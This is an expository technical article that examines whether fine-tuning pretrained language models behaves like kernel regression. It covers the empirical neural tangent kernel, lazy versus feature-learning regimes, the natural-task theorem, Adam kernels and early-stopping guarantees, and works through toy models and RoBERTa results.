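# Whether fine-tuning pretrained language models behaves like kernel regression

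## What it means to say that fine-tuning is kernel regression

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words. Its behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of adjustable numbers. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous collection of text. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as sorting film reviews or following instructions. Both stages use variants of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error.

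A language model with a hundred million weights can learn a task from a couple dozen labeled examples without overfitting. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) begins with this puzzle. One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning is much simpler than it looks because it barely changes the weights. For such small changes, the model's output is almost a linear function of the weight change, and training a linear model by gradient descent amounts to kernel regression, an older and well-understood statistical method. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and the kernel is the function that measures similarity. On this account, the pretrained weights completely determine the kernel, and fine-tuning only supplies a coefficient for each training example.

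If fine-tuning is kernel regression, it can reweight the sensitivities a pretrained model already has but cannot build new ones. People use the phrase "fine-tuning is kernel regression" for several claims of quite different strength, and whether it is right depends on which claim they mean.

### Two ways of posing the task

For example, a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanks during pretraining, can be fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Standard fine-tuning adds a new classification layer on top of the pretrained network. This layer converts the network's summary vector for a review into one score per class. The layer was not pretrained, so its weights start out random or come from a preliminary fit with the rest of the network frozen.

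Prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into a fill-in-the-blank problem like those the model saw in pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, it appends a phrase such as "It was [MASK]", where [MASK] marks the blank, and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as fillers. It keeps the pretrained output layer, and the model often gets the answer right before any fine-tuning. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, correctly classified 79% of the film-review sentences in the SST-2 dataset using this prompt and no further training. Fine-tuning on sixteen examples per class raised its accuracy to about 88%.

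The choice between adding a new layer and using a prompt determines which function the kernel account describes. With a new layer, the model's initial output has little to do with the task, so most of the learning has to happen during fine-tuning. A good prompt makes the initial output roughly right, so fine-tuning only has to correct it.

### From a Taylor expansion to a kernel

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for one output of the model on input $x$ with weights $\theta$, for instance the score for "great" minus the score for "terrible", and write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights. The first-order Taylor expansion around $\theta_0$ is the linearized model:

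$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\ \theta-\theta_0\rangle$$

The linearized model is linear in the weight change but usually not in the input, a distinction that Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) draw in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. As a function of text, it is as complicated as the network it comes from.

The gradient in that formula, $\phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, holds one number per weight: how fast the output on $x$ would rise if that weight rose a little. These numbers are the tangent features of $x$. They describe a review by the weights that matter to its score. The inner product of two such descriptions is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK:

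$$K(x,x')=\langle \phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$$

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced and named the kernel to study networks trained from scratch. "Empirical" means that the kernel is computed from an actual network of finite size. A small gradient step on $x'$ moves the weights along $\phi(x')$, which changes the output on $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x')$. Training on one review therefore shifts the score of another if both scores depend on the same weights in the same way, but not if the reviews' tangent features are orthogonal.

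Now train the linearized model on $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ with the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f_{\text{lin}}(x_i;\theta)-y_i)^2$. Let $r_i(t)=y_i-f_{\text{lin}}(x_i;\theta_t)$ be the residual, the part of the target still missing at time $t$. Gradient descent with very small steps and learning rate $\eta$ follows

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=\eta\sum_{i=1}^n r_i(t)\,\phi(x_i)$$

The tangent features in this equation never change, because the linearized model has the same gradient everywhere. So every update is a combination of the same $n$ vectors, and so is their total: $\theta_t-\theta_0=\sum_i \alpha_i(t)\,\phi(x_i)$ for some coefficients $\alpha_i(t)$. Putting that back into the linearized model gives

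$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_t)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i(t)\,K(x,x_i)$$

A hundred million weights have dropped out, leaving $n$ coefficients and a similarity function.

To find the coefficients, collect the residuals in a vector $r$ and the similarities between training examples in an $n\times n$ matrix $\mathbf K$. The residuals then obey $dr/dt=-\eta\,\mathbf K r$, with solution $r(t)=e^{-\eta \mathbf K t}\,r(0)$. If $\mathbf K$ is invertible they all shrink to zero, which forces $\alpha=\mathbf K^{-1}r(0)$. The fully trained linearized model is therefore

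$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_\infty)=f(x;\theta_0)+k(x)^\top\,\mathbf K^{-1}\,\big(y-f(X;\theta_0)\big)$$

where $k(x)$ lists the similarities of $x$ to the training examples, $y$ the targets, and $f(X;\theta_0)$ the pretrained model's outputs on the training inputs. This is kernel regression on the residuals, added to the pretrained output. The kernel predicts the pretrained model's mistakes, and the prediction serves as a correction. For a randomly initialized network the first term is noise, and much of the theory treats it as a nuisance. For a prompted language model it carries a good part of the answer, which is why Malladi and colleagues add the pretrained output back in when they run the kernel as a classifier.

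The derivation also suggests why fine-tuning on a few dozen examples might not lead to wild overfitting. Countless weight changes would fit the examples, but gradient descent starting from no change converges to the smallest one, which is built only from the examples' tangent features. Stopping early restrains the change further. Along an eigenvector of $\mathbf K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the residual decays as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first and may stop before fitting those with small eigenvalues, which Jacot and colleagues expect to be noisier. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, use this to explain why two to five passes over the data usually suffice. They treat a short fine-tuning run as roughly a ridge regression, which fits tangent features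 to the pretrained model's residuals by least squares, with a penalty on the squared size of the weight change. Longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty.

Squared loss keeps the argument simple, but classifiers and language models normally train on cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the correct answer. The argument still holds up to the weighted sum of similarities if we replace the residual with the negative of the output derivative, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. This derivative is near zero when the model already answers correctly with confidence, so such examples hardly change the weights. There is no longer a closed formula, so the coefficients have to be found numerically. Adam, the optimizer most people use for fine-tuning, rescales each weight's update separately and therefore requires a different kernel.

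### Why the real network might or might not comply

This derivation is correct, but it describes only the linearized model. When the real network is fine-tuned, the gradient changes as the weights move, so the kernel at step 500 may not resemble the kernel at step 0.

Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel stays constant throughout training in fully connected networks whose initial weights are independent Gaussian draws, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. In that limit, the kernel depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the particular draw. Lee and colleagues extended the result to the weights, showing that with a small enough learning rate, the training path of a network of large width $n$ stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the linearized network's path. Real networks have finite width, so these results hold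 only approximately for them. When Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps, the kernel grew noticeably at width 500 and stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

Width turned out to be one route among several. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, asked when a model of any kind can reduce its loss a great deal before its gradient changes much. For squared loss they arrived at the ratio

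$$\kappa=\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2}$$

that is, the distance to the target, times the curvature of the model in its weights, divided by the squared size of its gradient. If $\kappa$ is far below 1, training stays close to the linearized path. (The converse fails: a large $\kappa$ does not rule this out.) They called the phenomenon lazy training. Multiply a model's output by a large enough constant and almost any smooth model becomes lazy, provided its output starts near zero. They were not recommending it. The convolutional image networks in their experiments lost accuracy as they became lazier, and they concluded that laziness probably does not explain the success of deep learning. Nor does infinite width make laziness inevitable. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points to other infinite-width limits in which training is not lazy,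 and which can outperform the lazy ones.

Researchers therefore distinguish two regimes. In the lazy regime, tangent features stay nearly fixed and the network acts as a kernel method. In the feature-learning regime, which many papers call "rich", the features change substantially. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that changing the scale of the initial weights can move the same model from the lazy regime to the rich one.

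The algebra does not require $\theta_0$ to be random, so gradients taken at pretrained weights also give a valid kernel. Malladi and colleagues recount that Wei and colleagues used such a kernel for image classifiers in 2022 and came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues then applied the idea to language models. The classical guarantee does not carry over, because its proofs rely throughout on weights drawn from a Gaussian, and pretrained weights are not drawn that way.

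A guarantee at pretrained weights therefore needs a further assumption. Malladi and colleagues prove theirs for prompted tasks that the pretrained network would already solve in the limit of infinite width. Sun and Raskutti avoid that condition, but in their proof the pretrained weights never leave a small ball around the random starting point. Pretraining itself must then have been lazy, which is hard to reconcile with a language model acquiring almost all its abilities during that stage. For the language models people actually fine-tune, the evidence is experimental. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), a paper on an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains low-rank additions to the weight matrices, cites proofs for infinitely wide random networks but only empirical support for pretrained language models. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig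 and colleagues (2026) complain that several earlier papers hypothesized closeness to the linear model without quantifying it.

Researchers still use the approximation. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026), which concerns how to value individual training examples, discusses using pretrained weights as the reference point for eNTK regression. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) builds a theory of memory-efficient fine-tuning on the same formalism and checks for laziness in LLaMA-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights.

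### Kernel behavior

To make the claim testable, Malladi and colleagues adapted a definition from Woodworth and colleagues so that it applies to any starting weights. Training shows kernel behavior if two properties hold for an arbitrary fixed input $x$ and every step $t$:

- Linearization: the change in output is close to its first-order approximation, $f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\approx\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_{t-1}),\,\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rangle$.
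- Fixed features: the gradient stays close to its value before training, $\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$.

When both conditions hold, a step of plain gradient descent on example $x_t$ with output derivative $\chi_t$ changes the output on $x$ by about $-\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x,x_t)$, where $K$ stays the same throughout training. Summing these changes over all steps gives the kernel regression formula.

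Linearization as written concerns a single step, and any smooth model satisfies it if the step is small enough. At a low learning rate, whether fine-tuning meets the definition therefore depends almost entirely on whether the features stay fixed. The experiments in the same paper use a stricter version of linearization. They put the final fine-tuned weights into the Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights and check whether the result performs like the fine-tuned model. This version is more useful because it covers the whole run and can fail at any learning rate.

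The fixed-features condition can also be read strictly, to mean that the features themselves stay the same, or loosely, to mean only that the kernel does. Researchers usually check it by comparing the kernel before and after training. But if the tangent features of all inputs rotated together, their inner products would stay the same, so the kernel would not change even though the features had. A stable kernel is therefore slightly weaker evidence than stable features. Because the definition includes the word "approximately", anyone who measures kernel behavior also has to choose a tolerance.

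### A model with two weights

A minimal example is the model $f(x)=abx$, which has two weights and one input. The pretrained weights are $a=b=1$, and the single training point is at $x=1$, where the pretrained output is 1. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(bx,ax)$, so the tangent features at $x=1$ are $(1,1)$ and the kernel value is $1^2+1^2=2$.

Suppose the target is 1.2. The residual is 0.2, and kernel regression divides it by the kernel value, 2, to get the coefficient 0.1. The weight change is 0.1 times $(1,1)$, so the tangent solution is $a=b=1.1$. At these weights, the linearized model outputs exactly 1.2, while the real model outputs $1.1\times1.1=1.21$. If the target is 3 instead, the same arithmetic gives $a=b=2$, where the linearized model outputs 3 and the real model outputs 4. The outputs differ because raising both weights by $\delta$ makes the real output $1+2\delta+\delta^2$,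 and the linearized model omits the $\delta^2$.

Training the real model without approximation gives different weights. The two weights play symmetric roles, so gradient descent keeps them equal and stops where $a^2$ equals the target. Because the weights are equal, the kernel value at $x=1$, which is $a^2+b^2$, is twice the output.

| | Target 1.2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent solution, $a=b$ | 1.1 | 2 |
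| Real model's output at the tangent solution | 1.21 | 4 |
| Weights after exact training, $a=b$ | 1.095 | 1.732 |
| Kernel value at $x=1$, before and after exact training | 2 and 2.4 | 2 and 6 |
| The ratio $\kappa$ | 0.1 | 1 |

Training is close to lazy for the small correction but not for the large one, as expected from the ratio in Chizat and colleagues. Both columns use the same model, width and starting weights, and differ only in the distance to the target. This is why one might hope for kernel behavior from a pretrained model that already has the answer nearly right.

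For any two inputs, the kernel equals $(a^2+b^2)\,x\,x'$, so training multiplies every entry by the same factor. This does not change the predictions of kernel regression run to convergence, because the factor in $k(x)$ cancels its inverse in $\mathbf K^{-1}$. With target 3, the original kernel predicts $x+2x\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2=3x$. The exactly trained real model also computes $3x$, even though the kernel tripled during training and the real model at the tangent solution overshoots the target by a third.

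That agreement depends on the model having a single input coordinate. With a second coordinate, the model becomes $f(x)=a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$. If all four weights start at 1 and the model is trained on the point $(1,0)$ with target 3, the kernel changes from $2x_1x_1'+2x_2x_2'$ to $6x_1x_1'+2x_2x_2'$. Before training, a small gradient step on the input $(1,1)$ would have moved the outputs on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally. After training, the same step moves the output on $(1,0)$ three times as far as the output on $(0,1)$. Training has changed the shape of the kernel, and therefore how the model generalizes from later examples.

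*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar model, the diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own product of two weights, plus a second pair for negative coefficients. In such networks, the training regime affects the final solution as well as the path to it. Starting from zero output, lazy training reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while feature-learning training reaches a sparse one that uses few coordinates.

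### Three questions

Saying that fine-tuning is kernel regression raises three separate questions. The first is whether kernel regression with the eNTK scores as well as fine-tuning. The second is whether actual training follows the kernel, which is called kernel behavior. The third is whether the model's internal representations (its hidden-layer activations) stay the same. Much of the confusion in this area comes from answering one of these questions and reporting the result as an answer to another.

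Kernel regression can match fine-tuning's score even when training does not follow the kernel. With target 3, the two-weight model and its kernel produce identical predictions, yet the kernel triples during training. Malladi and colleagues state that a comparable score is necessary but not sufficient for kernel behavior. It shows that the pretrained model's gradients contain enough information to solve the task, but fine-tuning may still solve it another way. In practice, a gap in scores does not by itself rule out kernel behavior either, because a kernel classifier and a fine-tuning run can differ in loss, optimizer and stopping time, and any of these could cause the gap.

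Kernel behavior does not show that representations stay fixed. If the two-weight model instead starts at $a=0.1$ and $b=10$, its output at $x=1$ is again 1. Training it to a target of 3 changes mostly $a$, because the large $b$ makes the output so sensitive to it. The weight $a$ goes from 0.1 to about 0.3, while $b$ stays close to 10. The kernel value rises from 100.01 to 100.17, a change of less than 0.2%, and the Taylor expansion at the final weights gives 2.999 where the real model gives 3. This is kernel behavior by any reasonable tolerance, even though the model's one hidden activation, $ax$, has tripled.

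The tangent features include that activation, as the gradient with respect to $b$, but the other component is much larger, so a threefold change in the activation barely changes the whole vector. Jacot and colleagues note something similar for very wide networks, where each hidden activation moves less as width grows, but their collective movement stays significant and lets the lower layers learn. When papers describe the lazy regime as training with a "fixed representation", as Anguita and colleagues do, the safest reading is that "representation" refers to the tangent features.

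Stable activations in one layer also don't imply a stable kernel. With a third weight in front, the model becomes $f(x)=abcx$. If $a=100$ and $b=c=0.1$, training from output 1 to output 3 leaves $a$, and therefore the first layer's activation $ax$, almost unchanged, but $b$ and $c$ rise by 73% and the kernel triples. A researcher who examined only the first layer would see a stable representation and miss that the model had left the lazy regime. The inference does hold when only the output layer is trained, because the hidden activations cannot change and, as Lee and colleagues observe, the network is identical to its linearization.

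Each question needs its own measurement. Accuracy comparisons address the question about the score, while the Taylor expansion and the kernel before and after training help show whether training follows the kernel. The question about representations requires examining the activations themselves. Anguita and colleagues did this with an image network that they pretrained on 98 categories and fine-tuned on two more. They measured test accuracy, but also estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively occupied before and after fine-tuning, and how many of these the two states shared. Their theory predicted that certain changes to the initial weights would encourage feature learning. In the final layer, these changes led to a representation that was compressed and still aligned with the pretrained one, which accuracy alone could not have shown.

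## Theory: when a pretrained network should stay close to its linear approximation

The two-weight model stayed close to its linear approximation when its initial output was nearly right. Malladi and colleagues used the same idea in a theorem about language models. The theorem describes networks as their width grows without bound, so its relevance to real language models depends largely on what "nearly right" means in that limit and whether those models come close to it.

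### The natural-task premise

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on an example $(x,y)$ is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y)=\chi(x,y,\theta)\;\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\qquad \chi=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the direction in which training on the example changes the weights, and the output derivative $\chi$ scales that change. Suppose the model chooses between "great" and "terrible", $f$ is the difference between their scores, and the loss is cross-entropy. Then the size of $\chi$ equals the probability the model gives the wrong word. It is 0.01 when the model gives the right word a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 when it gives both words equal probability. A model can be accurate and still have a large $\chi$. If it gives the right word a probability of 0.6 on every example, it always chooses correctly, but the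 size of $\chi$ is 0.4 each time.

Malladi and colleagues then imagine repeating the same pretraining, with the same data and optimizer, at every width $n$. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, $n$ is the length of the vector that represents each word inside the network. They call a task natural in the infinite-width limit if, for every example of the task,

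$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\chi(x,y,f^n)=0$$

where $f^n$ is the pretrained model of width $n$ before any fine-tuning. A wide enough model would then be practically certain of the right answer from the start.

The argument for this premise is that a good prompt turns the task into another fill-in-the-blank problem. Wider models fill in blanks better, so an infinitely wide one should make no mistakes. The prompt counts as part of the example, so the same reviews can form a natural task with one prompt but not with another.

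The last step of this argument is a questionable idealization. A perfect predictor of text would reproduce the uncertainty in text. Some people write "It was terrible" after a sentence that an annotator would label positive, so the ideal probability of "great" is often below 1, regardless of the network's width.

### The theorem and its conditions

For a natural task, Malladi and colleagues prove that prompt-based fine-tuning has both properties of kernel behavior, linearization and fixed features, as the width goes to infinity. They also need several conditions on the network and its training:

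- The network's computation is a Tensor Program, meaning a sequence of matrix multiplications, coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinear functions and averages. Greg Yang developed this formalism to work out how every quantity in a network scales with width. It covers Transformers.
- The network is stable: its activations and outputs do not blow up as it gets wider.
- The network is non-trivial: some sequence of training examples can change its output by an amount that does not vanish with width.
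- The activation function is smooth (tanh, or a smooth approximation to the common ReLU function).
- Learning rates scale suitably with width. Plain gradient descent keeps its pretraining rates. An optimizer that uses only the signs of gradients needs its pretraining rate multiplied by $\chi_{\max}$, the largest output derivative on the fine-tuning data before training.

The theorem assumes that the number of training steps stays constant while the width grows. In the experiments, RoBERTa-base has a width of 768 and trains for about 1,000 steps on a two-class task with sixteen examples per class. The theorem gives no error bound for a particular width, so we cannot use it to determine whether 768 is wide enough for 1,000 steps.

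The formal statement of linearization divides both sides by $\chi_{\max}$. Without this division it would be trivial, because the total change in the output shrinks to zero along with $\chi_{\max}$. The theorem therefore describes the form of the output change only in the limit where that change vanishes. It does not cover a very wide network that still has a lot to learn.

The proof treats a small output derivative $\chi$ as a small learning rate. Earlier work by Yang and Edward Hu showed that infinitely wide networks fall into either the kernel regime or the feature-learning regime, depending on how their initial weights and learning rates scale with width $n$. In plain gradient descent, each weight update is the learning rate times $\chi$ times the gradient of the output. If $\chi$ shrinks like $n^{-d}$ for some positive $d$, the effect is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $n^{-d}$,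 which is enough to move a network from the feature-learning regime to the kernel regime. $\chi$ also stays small throughout training, because each step changes the output by an amount proportional to $\chi$ and so can only change $\chi$ by a similar amount.

The result depends entirely on its premise. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new parts to the network, so mathematically it is more pretraining. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that if pretraining was in the feature-learning regime and $\chi$ does not vanish, fine-tuning will not show kernel behavior.

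### The mechanism in a linear network

An appendix to the paper works through a network with three layers and no nonlinearity, $f(x)=v^\top W U x$, where $v$ stays frozen and gradient descent trains $W$ and $U$. One step on the example $x_1$, with output derivative $\chi$, changes the two matrices by

$$\Delta W=-\eta_W\,\chi\,v\,(Ux_1)^\top,\qquad \Delta U=-\eta_U\,\chi\,W^\top v\,x_1^\top$$

Multiplying out the new product of matrices gives three terms for the change in the output on $x$:

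$$\Delta f(x)=v^\top\Delta W\,Ux\;+\;v^\top W\,\Delta U\,x\;+\;v^\top\Delta W\,\Delta U\,x$$

The terms with a single $\Delta$ are the linear approximation. They add up to $-\chi K(x,x_1)$, where

$$K(x,x_1)=\eta_W\|v\|^2\langle Ux,Ux_1\rangle+\eta_U\|W^\top v\|^2\langle x,x_1\rangle$$

is the eNTK with each layer's learning rate built in. The remaining term comes from both layers changing at once, like the $\delta^2$ in the two-weight model, and it equals

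$$\eta_W\eta_U\,\chi^2\,\|v\|^2\langle x_1,x\rangle\,f(x_1)$$

The sizes of these terms depend on how the learning rates and weights scale with the width $n$. The appendix uses the maximal update parametrization (μP), which keeps the network stable as the width grows while letting every layer learn features. Under μP, $\eta_U$ grows like $n$, $\|v\|^2$ shrinks like $1/n$, and $\eta_W$ stays constant, so the powers of $n$ cancel. The linear part is then of order $\chi$, and the extra term is of order $\chi^2$.

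During pretraining $\chi$ is of order 1, so once the network's output has grown to normal size, the extra term is comparable to the linear part and the linear approximation fails. On a natural task $\chi$ tends to zero, and the extra term becomes negligible compared with the linear part. If all the other factors were 1, the extra term would be 1% of the linear part for an output derivative $\chi$ of 0.01, and 30% for 0.3.

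The kernel stays fixed for a similar reason. Training affects it only through $Ux$ and $W^\top v$, which change much less during fine-tuning than they did during pretraining. The kernel still reflects how pretraining changed $U$ and $W$, so in this picture the network learns its features during pretraining, and fine-tuning uses them as they are.

### Why a new classification layer breaks the premise

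If the new layer in standard fine-tuning starts out random, its scores are unrelated to the labels, so on a balanced two-class task the model gives the wrong class a probability of about one half on average. Widening the pretrained network does not reduce this probability, so $\chi$ cannot tend to zero and the task cannot be natural.

In their experiments, Malladi and colleagues instead fit the new layer before fine-tuning. This makes the output derivative smaller at the start, but the theorem applies only if the derivative also goes to zero as the network gets wider.

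Assuming that pretraining also took place in the kernel regime does not justify the kernel account of fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues cite another result of Yang and Hu, which shows that if an infinitely wide network is pretrained in the kernel regime and then given a new output layer, fine-tuning it is the same as training from scratch. Such pretraining changes the hidden layers too little to transfer anything useful.

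### Checking the premise on RoBERTa

Malladi and colleagues propose a test of naturalness that needs little compute. It compares two models that differ only in width and checks whether the wider one has smaller output derivatives before fine-tuning. They ran it on RoBERTa-base (width 768) and RoBERTa-large (width 1,024) and reported the average over each dataset.

| Dataset | Task | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
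|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MR | sentiment | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| CR | sentiment | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| MPQA | opinion polarity | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Subj | subjectivity | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| QNLI | inference | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| RTE | inference | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| QQP | paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.52 |

This is weak support. The average fell on four datasets (by only 0.01 on two of them), stayed level on two and rose on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper than RoBERTa-base, so even the clear drop on MR may not be due to width. Malladi and colleagues note the difference in depth and explain that public models differing only in width are hard to find.

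The test has little power, so it is only weak evidence against the premise. If the output derivative fell like $1/\sqrt n$, increasing $n$ from 768 to 1,024 would reduce it by only 13%, for example from 0.32 to 0.28. Other differences between the models could easily mask a gap that small.

The absolute values are more of a problem, because the theorem requires the derivative to be small on every example and its error terms depend on the largest one. With its prompt, RoBERTa-base misclassifies 21% of SST-2 before fine-tuning, and on each of those sentences it puts more than half the probability on the wrong word. So even on one of the model's best tasks, $\chi_{\max}$ is above 0.5 in any sample that includes such a sentence. On RTE the average is 0.48, about what random guessing would give, yet kernel regression still comes close to fine-tuning. The kernel's success on RTE is therefore probably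 not due to the model having nearly solved the task before fine-tuning.

### A kernel for Adam

The argument so far concerns plain gradient descent, and Adam needs a kernel of its own. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the former by the square root of the latter. Early in training with a small learning rate, the weights have hardly moved and recent gradients are nearly equal. The ratio is then close to $g/|g|$, which is the sign of the gradient. This simplified optimizer is known as SignGD:

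$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t;\theta_{t-1})\big)$$

With a single training example per step, the gradient is $\chi_t$ times the gradient of the output, so its sign splits into a product of signs. If linearization and fixed features hold, the output on another input $x$ changes by

$$f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\chi_t)\,\langle\phi(x),\,\mathrm{sign}(\phi(x_t))\rangle$$

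where $\phi$ again stands for the tangent features at the pretrained weights. The inner product on the right is the kernel that Malladi and colleagues derive for early Adam training.

This kernel is asymmetric because the optimizer keeps only the signs of the training example's tangent features when it computes the update, while the other input's features keep their sizes because they determine how sensitive its output is to that update. For example, let $\phi(x)=(3,1)$ and $\phi(x')=(1,-2)$. The ordinary eNTK between the two inputs is $3-2=1$ in both directions. The sign-based kernel gives $3-1=2$ for the effect of training on $x'$ on the output at $x$, so a step that raises the score of $x'$ also raises the score of $x$. In the other direction it gives $1-2=-1$, so a step that raises the score of $x$ lowers the score of $x'$.

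The derived kernel is asymmetric, and ordinary kernel regression assumes a symmetric one, so Malladi and colleagues had to use a less standard solver. They also tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both inputs' features. This version isn't derived from the training dynamics, but it is easier to work with. The two kernels scored about the same on most tasks. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, the derived kernel scored 22.7% with sixteen examples per class and the symmetric one 58.1%. The researchers suspect that the solver causes the poor results in cases like this.

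Replacing Adam with SignGD does not seem to reduce accuracy much. RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on sixteen examples per class scored 87.6% on SST-2 with SignGD and 88.3% with Adam. On the inference dataset MNLI, it scored 62.1% with SignGD and 56.8% with Adam. The two optimizers could still follow different paths to similar scores.

The natural-task theorem relies on small output derivatives producing small updates, but SignGD discards the size of the derivative and moves every weight as far for a nearly solved example as for a badly wrong one. For SignGD, the theorem therefore requires the fine-tuning learning rate to shrink in proportion to $\chi_{\max}$. Malladi and colleagues defend this condition by noting that practitioners use smaller learning rates for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Still, for Adam, small updates are an assumption about the learning rate and no longer follow from the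 model's competence at the task.

### Where the Adam kernel stops working

The derivation depends on having one example per step. With several, Adam takes the sign of the summed gradient, which generally differs from the sum of the individual signs. Suppose the batch contains the same $x$ and $x'$, and both outputs should rise. If both output derivatives have size 0.5, the weighted sum of the tangent features is $(2,-0.5)$, so the first weight goes up and the second goes down. If the derivative on $x'$ then falls to 0.1 because the model has mostly learned that example, the sum becomes $(1.6,0.3)$ and both weights go up. The second weight's update reverses even though neither input's tangent features have changed. The effect of one example therefore depends on how wrong the model is about the other, which no fixed similarity function between pairs of inputs can express.

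Littwin and Yang (2023), in *Adaptive Optimization in the ∞-Width Limit*, showed that Adam has a counterpart of the neural tangent limit for infinitely wide networks. In this limit, the change in the network's output depends nonlinearly on the output derivatives, whereas under gradient descent it depends on them linearly. No kernel therefore describes general Adam training with large batches. The sign approximation also fails later in training, because Adam's averages then mix gradients computed at quite different weights.

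The network still learns no features in this limit. Its tangent features stay fixed and its output remains linear in the weight change, so it meets both parts of the definition of kernel behavior. But the trained model is not a kernel regression on its training examples, so for Adam, a successful test of linearization and fixed features does not show that the kernel formula holds.

*Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) shows that training with Adam and similar optimizers falls into either the kernel regime or the feature-learning regime, as it does with gradient descent. With the default scaling in common software such as PyTorch and the largest stable learning rate, gradient descent ends up in the kernel regime as width grows, while Adam ends up in the feature-learning regime. Results about gradient descent therefore may not hold for Adam. Fine-tuning normally uses much lower learning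 rates, however, so this does not show that fine-tuning with Adam learns features.

### A guarantee without the natural-task premise

Sun and Raskutti prove a guarantee for gradient descent that does not require the pretrained model to be nearly perfect. They consider a Transformer-like network that predicts a number, fine-tuned on $N$ noisy examples. If the network is wide enough and training stops at the right moment, then with high probability the expected squared error is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$.

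Sun and Raskutti's bound has three parts. The bias, which is the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted, shrinks during training. The variance, which comes from fitting noise, grows, and so does a third term for the kernel's drift from its starting value. The two growing terms favor stopping early. The best stopping time depends on the noise level and on how far the pretrained function is from the target. Both are unknown in practice, so in their experiments Sun and Raskutti stop training when the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

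Several of Sun and Raskutti's assumptions are routine: bounded data, well-behaved noise, a smooth activation function and a kernel matrix of full rank. They also divide the attention scores by the dimension, rather than by its square root as in ordinary Transformers, and leave out positional encodings. They require the pretrained model's average squared error on the new task to stay bounded, which is far weaker than requiring it to vanish. The limiting kernel must also be able to express the difference between the pretrained function and the target.

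The strong assumption is lazy pretraining, which here means that the pretrained weights lie within a distance of order $n^{-1/2}$ of their random starting point. Near that point, the network's gradient changes slowly as the weights move. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little further, so the kernel stays nearly constant.

The drawback is that pretraining hardly affects the kernel. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel depends on the architecture and not on the training data, so pretraining improves the network's starting output but not its tangent features. A second theorem extends the guarantee to a network with a random new output layer, which loses the better starting output too. By Yang and Hu's result, pretraining makes no difference to such a network in the infinite-width limit. The bound may well be correct there, but it does not explain why starting from a pretrained model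 would help.

The experiments concern a refinement of the theory, which predicts that the network needs fewer examples if the kernel's eigenvalues fall off faster. The error should shrink like $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ measures the speed of the fall-off. Sun and Raskutti estimated $\beta$ for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, using 100 examples from each dataset. They got 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for MRPC and 0.51 for RTE, and the model learned the three tasks in that order during fine-tuning. The order was also as predicted for three regression datasets.

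However, the formula predicts only a small difference. The exponents for Amazon reviews and RTE are 0.55 and 0.50, so with equal constants their errors at 500 examples would differ by about a quarter. In the experiment, the model had nearly mastered the reviews by that point, while RTE was still the slowest and worst of the three tasks. The order fits the theory, but most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps from RTE being a harder task.

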